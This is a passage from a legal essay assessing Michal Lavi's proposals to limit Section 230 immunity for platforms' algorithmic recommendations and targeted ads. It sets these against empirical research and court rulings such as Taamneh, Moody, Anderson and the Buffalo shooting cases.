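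She expects much less from private lawsuits. Treating a platform as the direct publisher of its software's recommendations might be "far-reaching", and public figures would still have to prove actual malice. An FTC finding might support a claim that the company designed its algorithm negligently, although the law on that duty has yet to develop. Removing immunity would therefore achieve little by itself, and most of the pressure on platforms would have to come from the FTC. Section 5 is imperfectly suited to this, because it defines an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC would have to show that the biased feed had injured the people reading it, as well as Biden's reputation.

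### Targeted advertising

In the real case, the Trump campaign paid Facebook to show the video. The 2020 article had no separate category for advertising, but here Lavi makes it the clearest exception to immunity because of how much the platform contributes. Facebook's Pixel is code that advertisers put on their websites to track visitors and build audiences for later advertisements. Custom Audiences matches an advertiser's contact list to Facebook profiles, and Lookalike Audiences finds people who resemble an existing group. With these tools, a campaign can send a false story to the voters most likely to believe it. Hardly anyone else sees these "dark ads", so journalists and opponents may not know there is a false story to rebut.

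Lavi argues that such targeting is always policy directed because its purpose is to advance the advertiser's agenda. In her view, the platform also helps develop the message by choosing who sees it and when, but she does not treat the platform as the speaker. Automated auctions place an enormous number of advertisements, many of which fall somewhere between falsehood and exaggeration, and a platform that had to check them all would reject too many.

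She proposes "knowledge-based distributor liability" instead. Victims, members of the public or civil society groups would report an advertisement as false, and the platform would be liable only if it left the advertisement up and the content was false. She thinks platforms would not remove too much, since they earn their money from advertising.

That is less reassuring for political advertising than for advertising in general. According to a TechCrunch headline in her footnotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, expected politicians' advertisements to bring in 0.5% of the company's revenue in 2020. Twitter had already given up most political advertising. A platform facing new liability could do the same, and she acknowledges elsewhere in the article that a ban would leave candidates with fewer ways to reach voters.

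Lavi describes two remedies. The first is enforcement by the FTC, which could investigate complaints, negotiate a settlement or seek an order requiring the platform to stop. She puts the penalties at up to $40,000 for each violation of the order. She argues that the agency can act against political messages, even though they sell no product, because platforms are paid for the targeting and are likely to mislead the consumers of their services. The second remedy, which she takes from the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, is a defamation suit against a platform that ignored a report. People who could prove some other legally recognized harm might sue for negligence.

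The Biden campaign itself had notified Facebook about the advertisement on Biden, so Facebook could not have claimed ignorance. But Facebook would not know that an advertisement was false just because the opposing candidate said so. FactCheck.org, which Lavi cites, wrote in its headline that the advertisement "misleads", a weaker charge than fabrication. *Sullivan* is also an awkward precedent for her, because it arose from a paid political advertisement in the *New York Times*. The Supreme Court held that the payment made no difference, and feared that newspapers would otherwise stop carrying such advertisements.

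The Biden case was also unusually easy to detect because the victim knew about it. The only people who can report a true dark ad are those the advertiser targeted because they were likely to believe it. Lavi recognizes that personalized targeting makes enforcement difficult and hopes the FTC can partly make up for this.

Her two articles reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Under her 2020 duty of safety by design, a platform may be liable if a feed that simply follows users' interests recommends an ISIS recruitment video, but under the 2021 article it is immune if that feed recommends the Biden story. She defends the difference in a footnote, arguing that incitement can lead to deaths and that losing some lawful posts that encourage violence is less serious than losing useful political speech. The 2021 article applies liability after notice to advertisements rather than to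 users' posts, as in 2020. It does not repeat the safe haven or damages for loss of chance.

### Do recommendations have these effects?

Both articles assume that recommendations push susceptible people towards extreme or false material. That could mean that people see more of it, that they come to believe it, or that some become violent, and the evidence for each is different.

In an early study of exposure, *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole* (2015), Derek O'Callaghan and colleagues collected the videos that YouTube listed as related to those of English- and German-language far-right channels. They found that a person who opened a far-right video was likely to be offered more. The study followed links between videos, so it could not show how many people clicked the links or what those people already believed.

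A 2023 study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans in 2020 and what each of them watched. Only about 6% watched any video from an extremist channel. Most of the viewing came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe. The company had changed its recommendation system in 2019, so this result does not refute the 2015 study. But it suggests that by the time Lavi wrote, YouTube was mostly showing extremist videos to people who were already interested in them.

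For false news, Lavi relies on *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues. They traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. The study provides strong evidence about sharing but little about recommendations, especially since Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. Lavi classifies users' sharing as hosting, for which the platform stays immune.

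Lavi's main example of a policy-directed system is Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014. For a week, Facebook withheld some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of about 689,000 people. The largest change was a shift of roughly one word in a thousand in the users' own posts. Lavi overstates the experiment when she writes that some users saw only negative posts.

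Newer experiments test beliefs directly, and their results differ. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube. The researchers controlled how one-sided its recommendations were. Slanted recommendations changed some of what people chose to watch but had no consistent effect on their opinions about policies such as gun control. The exposure was short, so the experiments could have missed a slow effect over months.

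*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, a 2026 paper by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment that assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasized. Their party identification and dislike of the other side did not change. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it.

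That supports Lavi's view that a feed can change political opinion, but it also shows how hard her legal test would be to apply. The researchers found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Under Lavi's test, X's immunity would depend on whether the company wanted that result or the software was responding to what users clicked on, and the researchers could not tell which from the outside.

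Lavi would impose the most liability for advertising, but its effects are weaker than her language about subverting voters' decisions suggests. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month online campaign against Trump aimed at 2 million voters in five swing states. The campaign raised turnout among people leaning towards Biden by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it among those leaning towards Trump by 0.3 points. The advertisements were not fake news, and the study measured turnout rather than choice of candidate. Effects of that size could still matter in a very close election.

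None of these experiments measured violence, and it's hard to see how they could have, because attacks are so rare that a sample of several thousand people would probably contain no attackers. A recommendation may still have contributed to a particular attack, but no experiment supports the 2020 article's assumption that recommendations cause terrorism. There is now better evidence for regulating political feeds than for regulating recommendations of terrorist content, although Lavi proposes stricter rules for the latter.

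### Keller's objections

In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, accepts that amplification does real damage but doubts that the law can restrict it without suppressing lawful speech. Lavi said in 2020, as many reformers do, that no longer recommending a post is milder than deleting it. Keller replies that the milder step gets no more leeway under the Constitution. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), a case about limits on sexual programmes on cable television, the Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must pass the same test as a law banning it.

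Keller's practical objection is that platforms protect themselves by suppressing too much. The Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Smith v. California* (1959), rejecting strict liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books because frightened booksellers would also stop selling lawful ones. False complaints worsen the problem, as when Ecuador's government used bogus copyright notices to get critical news reports taken down. Demotion is also harder to challenge than deletion because the speaker may never notice it. Keller argues that if platforms could reliably recognize illegal posts, it would make more sense to require them to delete the posts than merely to stop recommending them.

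Lavi's 2021 proposal avoids most of this objection because it leaves policy neutral recommendations immune. The duty she proposed for terrorist content is more open to it. Keller lists YouTube's deletion of videos documenting war crimes in Syria among the mistakes of filtering software. Language models have since become much better at interpreting context. In a 2025 experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 users of X according to how much hostility to the other party each post expressed. Ten days of re-ranking shifted users' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But it is harder to judge whether a post is unlawful than whether it is hostile.

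Keller's essay leaves out advertisements, but its Ecuador example also applies to Lavi's proposal for them. In the last week of an election, a campaign could report its opponent's truthful advertisements and count on a cautious platform to remove them. Keller describes safeguards from other notice systems, including penalties for false complaints and a chance for the speaker to appeal, but Lavi does not include them in her rule.

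Policy-directed algorithms raise a different constitutional problem. Lower courts have treated ranking as editorial speech by the platform. Keller finds that argument weak against a law aimed at illegal posts, but stronger against one that reaches lawful speech. Lavi repeats her 2020 answer that a platform claiming a speaker's rights should accept a speaker's liability. Her answer works for defamation, since a newspaper can be sued for a libel it chooses to print, but it does not justify an FTC order against a feed merely for favouring one candidate, because a newspaper is free to do that on its front page.

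The FTC would have a stronger case if a platform told users that the feed followed only their interests while secretly promoting a candidate. It could then act against the deception without deciding which stories deserved to be seen. Keller herself considers consumer protection law a possible basis for regulation, because its rules need not single out particular speech.

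## 2021 to 2026: Courts, Congress and critics

In 2021, the year "Targeting Exceptions" appeared, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a lawsuit over YouTube's recommendations that later reached the Supreme Court. ISIS attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act because YouTube had hosted ISIS videos and recommended them to users. According to the Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because the algorithms merely amplified the videos. Section 230 did not bar the family's separate claim that YouTube had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but the judges rejected that claim on other grounds, and the family did not ask the Supreme Court to revive it.

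The same opinion let another suit go ahead. In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov, acting for ISIS, killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the aiding-and-abetting provision of 2016. The Supreme Court decided both cases on May 18, 2023.

### Aiding and abetting

Congress had named *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) as the model for these claims. In that case, a court held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a break-in. She was not there, but she had kept the books of his stolen-goods business for years. The Supreme Court explained in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) that the model requires a wrongful act, a helper who is generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and help that is knowing and substantial. Alassaf's family had plausibly alleged everything except the knowing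 and substantial help.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a company must have assisted the attack itself to be liable. General help to ISIS is enough only if it is so systematic that it amounts to taking part in everything ISIS does. The family did not claim that anyone had planned the Istanbul attack on the platforms or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. They mostly complained that the companies knew ISIS was using the platforms and did too little to stop it. Thomas called this "passive nonfeasance" and found that communications companies have no duty to cut off customers who use their services for crime. He described the recommendation algorithms as "merely part of the infrastructure", because they matched any content with any user likely to view it.

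The Gonzalez complaint was materially the same, so the Court sent that case back in a short unsigned opinion. It saw no need to interpret Section 230 because the complaint stated "little if any claim for relief". The justices had seemed reluctant from the start. Justice Elena Kagan said at the hearing that she and her colleagues "are not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet" (quoted in Shanes, Sweeney and Jovanovic, 2023, *The Taamneh and Gonzalez Rulings, Explained*).

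The outcome supports Lavi's view that these plaintiffs would have lost without Section 230. It is weaker evidence for her view that proximate cause was the main obstacle, because the Court applied the test for aiding and abetting, which depends on how culpable the helper was as well as on the link to the injury. A shop that carelessly sells a gun to a man who has just threatened his neighbour might be liable for negligence without being his accomplice.

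*Taamneh* also creates difficulties for her scheme. Lavi treats hosting as a background risk and targeting as the company's own act, whereas Thomas saw both as the ordinary running of a platform. If a company has no existing duty to remove terrorists it knows about, her rule on removal after notice needs an Act of Congress. However, the Court relied on the parties' descriptions of the algorithms, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that other allegations and a fuller record might lead to other conclusions. TLBlog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* criticises the Court for using that label.

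### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court came closer to the question, though the case was about the First Amendment. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove and arrange posts. Justice Kagan wrote that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to present them. In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". It sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law.

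That footnote makes nearly the same distinction between policy neutral and policy directed feeds that Lavi made in 2021. The overlap is awkward for her test, because the feed that would lose immunity under it has the strongest claim to constitutional protection under *Moody*.

Two months later, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, used *Moody* against a platform. TikTok's "For You Page" had shown Nylah Anderson, aged ten, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to film themselves choking until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother alleged that TikTok already knew that its software was sending these videos to children and that several had died.

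In the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects only information from others. The claims about the recommendation could therefore continue. But Shwartz left open what would happen if a child had searched for the video, which Nylah had not done. TikTok had also conceded that its algorithm was like those in *Moody*, and another company might not.

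*Anderson* supports Lavi's 2020 claim that courts could deny immunity without new legislation, though Shwartz reached that result by a different argument. Lavi argued that software helps to develop someone else's post by changing its context, whereas Shwartz treated the recommendation as TikTok's speech from the start. Shwartz also quoted a complaint by Thomas that closely resembles Lavi's objection to platforms that present themselves as speakers in one court and conduits in the next.

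Her rule also goes further than Lavi's, since neither of Lavi's articles would clearly support Nylah's mother's claim. Under the 2021 article, TikTok's software would probably count as policy neutral, and so be immune, because it relied on users' ages, other demographic details and online behaviour. The 2020 duty of safety by design covers only unprotected speech, and a dangerous dare may well be protected. Lavi has since written about recommendations to children in a separate article, *Targeting Children: Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024).

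Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, was closer to Lavi on the question of knowledge. Before 1996, a publisher was liable for a libel whether or not it knew about it, but a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Matey thought Congress had abolished only the publisher's liability, so TikTok could be sued for continuing to host and recommend videos it knew were killing children. He read the existing statute as allowing the kind of liability after notice that Lavi had proposed, and he did not limit it to terrorist posts or advertisements.

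Goldman (2024) strongly criticized the ruling in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Even McBrien (2024), who supported the result, criticized the court's reasoning in his article *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, an article in a George Mason University law journal, warned of a new "moderator's dilemma". If selecting posts makes them the company's own speech, a company runs the least risk by selecting nothing, the same problem that Prodigy raised.

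### Charleston and Buffalo

The Fourth Circuit, which covers South Carolina, took the opposite view in February 2025. In 2015 the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston. The Reverend Clementa Pinckney was one of the victims, and his daughter sued Facebook. She argued that its software promoted racist material because such material keeps people engaged, and that this had radicalized Roof.

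Judge Barbara Keenan, writing for the majority in the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), compared Facebook to a newspaper that puts the stories most likely to sell copies above the fold. She reasoned that the plaintiff could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without objecting to the kind of posts it favoured, so the claim treated Facebook as the publisher of those posts. Keenan acknowledged the research on social media's harms, and cited the emotional contagion experiment that Lavi uses, but said that only Congress could change Section 230.

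Judge Allison Rushing dissented on one point, following Katzmann in *Force*. She agreed that the newsfeed was immune but thought that "Groups You Should Join" messages were Facebook's own words. The majority replied that the plaintiff had not alleged in the complaint that Roof saw such a message or joined a particular hate group because of one. It expressly left open whether Section 230 protects group recommendations.

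The majority also said that the daughter would have lost even without Section 230. South Carolina law requires an injury to be a natural and probable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Her complaint did not say how long Roof had spent on Facebook or how he had become radicalized there, and it traced the start of his radicalization to a Google search in 2012. Goldman pointed out in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that changing Section 230 would not have changed the result. This point is much closer to what Lavi said in 2020 than anything in *Taamneh*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

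New York's courts eventually reached the same result. On May 14, 2022, a teenager who believed that immigrants and people of colour were deliberately replacing white people drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black part of Buffalo. He killed ten people and wounded three. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and several other companies. A trial judge let the suits continue, but in July 2025 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

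Justice Stephen Lindley rejected *Anderson*, reasoning that it would make platforms liable for every libel their software recommended. He added that even if *Anderson* were right, the companies would still win, because the First Amendment would then protect the recommendations as their own speech. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. TikTok had not raised the First Amendment in *Anderson*, so the Third Circuit did not have to address it.

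Lindley's argument is strong here because the plaintiffs had conceded that the racist material was protected speech. It would be weaker against a claim about unprotected incitement, the main subject of Lavi's 2020 proposal. Because of the same concession, the duty she proposed would probably not have helped the Buffalo families. Lindley also held that software designed to maximize engagement does more than follow users, and so falls outside the *Moody* footnote. Lavi's two categories left that uncertain. Under his reading, an engagement-driven feed is the company's own expression and therefore gets more protection.

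The dissenters, in an opinion by Justice Henry Nowak, read the complaints as claims about addiction. They pointed to notifications sent through the night, autoplaying videos and endless feeds, none of which depends on the posts' content. Lindley replied that nobody could plausibly claim the gunman would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. It did not rely on Section 230 in ruling for Meta, Google and Reddit. In an unsigned opinion, the court called the gunman's crime "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, says the opinion is only six paragraphs long. The court limited its ruling to cases where an addictive design harms someone other than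 the user. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissenters cited the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict".

Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged a wrongfully addictive design. Four of the seven judges therefore accepted that allegation, and the claim failed only on causation. The outcome is the best support so far for Lavi's ranking of the two obstacles.

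Halligan's opinion is less encouraging about Lavi's solution, loss of chance. Halligan knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime, and she warned that liability based on a correlation between social media use and violence would be extremely broad. Loss of chance awards damages on much the same kind of evidence. Lavi could answer that she would use it only against companies that knowingly left unprotected material in place, a far smaller group than all companies whose users later commit crimes.

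### Suits over addictive design

Plaintiffs who harm themselves, or whose own health suffers, do not have to show that a platform led a stranger to commit murder. They have also avoided Section 230 by suing over features that the company built itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which displayed how fast a user was travelling and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the alleged danger did not depend on the content of anyone's message.

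In 2026 a young woman in Los Angeles won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves. This is the same point Lindley made about cat videos, but Meta raised it after a trial.

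That August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in a large group of similar federal suits. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, as Law360 reported in *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A judge can still dismiss a suit under Section 230. But a company that fails to get a dismissal must usually go through a trial before it can appeal, and in the meantime the plaintiffs can demand its internal documents, a stage the terrorism plaintiffs never reached.

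Lavi also thinks of safety by design as a form of product liability, but these suits give her little precedent because they have made progress by avoiding content. A jury can decide that notifications at two in the morning are bad for a child without knowing what they were about, but under Lavi's duty it would have to decide whether the recommended post was incitement.

### Two bills in Congress

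The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act resembles her 2020 position more closely. Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo introduced it in 2020 and again in 2021, but it did not become law. It would have removed Section 230 immunity from large platforms when their software ranked or recommended material directly relevant to a claim under the Anti-Terrorism Act or two civil rights statutes. Platforms would have kept immunity for arrangements that any user can understand, such as a chronological feed, and for the results of a user's own search.

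The bill removed a defence without creating a new claim, so plaintiffs would still have had to win under the existing statutes. *Taamneh* later showed how hard that is for terrorism victims. In the Charleston case, Pinckney's daughter also invoked both civil rights statutes, but she abandoned one claim on appeal by failing to argue it and filed the other more than two years too late. Lavi's scheme at least tries to address what happens after immunity is removed, through partial damages and regulatory fines.

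The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require social media companies to take reasonable care in designing and running recommendation algorithms to prevent foreseeable physical injury or death. A company that failed to do so would lose its immunity, and injured people could sue it. The bill closely resembles safety by design, since both apply a negligence standard to the recommendation.

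The bill is broader than Lavi's proposal because it does not limit the duty to unprotected speech. It could therefore cover the Blackout Challenge, but it would also be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It has no safe haven like hers, so a careful company could not be sure in advance that it had done enough. The Buffalo suits might still have failed under the bill, because it requires the injury to be foreseeable, and New York's highest court held that the shooting was not a foreseeable result of how the platforms worked.

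### The case for immunity

The best argument for keeping immunity is that a platform with millions of posts has to put them in some order, and every order favours some over others. If recommending a post makes the company liable, then in practice so does hosting it. Lindley adopted this argument from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, made a historical version of it in a brief in *Gonzalez*, describing recommendation systems as direct descendants of the curation Congress set out to protect in 1996.

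Mike Masnick, who defends Section 230, argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's real benefit is getting bad lawsuits thrown out as early as possible. A small site can't afford years of litigation, even if it would eventually win. The Knight Institute and six other groups warned of collateral censorship in their brief in *Taamneh*.

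Goldman's observation about causation makes this harder to answer. If victims of violence would lose their lawsuits anyway, removing immunity would only make those lawsuits longer and more expensive, while making it riskier for platforms to carry everyone else's lawful posts. Lavi's own account of causation supports the premise that victims would lose.

None of these critics names Lavi. They are answering plaintiffs' lawyers and judges such as Shwartz, and some of their objections do not apply to her. Under her 2021 article, a platform could keep hosting political posts and ranking them by users' interests without fear of a suit. For terrorist content, she could reply that she proposes other remedies because victims would probably lose in court, and that the safe haven would spare careful companies most of the risk.

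Lavi has a weaker answer on early dismissal. A judge can seldom tell from the complaint alone whether a company took reasonable care, what it knew, or whether it met the conditions of the safe haven, because these are questions of fact. Enforcement by a regulator would reduce the problem, since one agency can choose its cases in a way that thousands of private plaintiffs cannot be expected to. But Lavi also wants private negligence suits, and those would impose the cost that Masnick describes.
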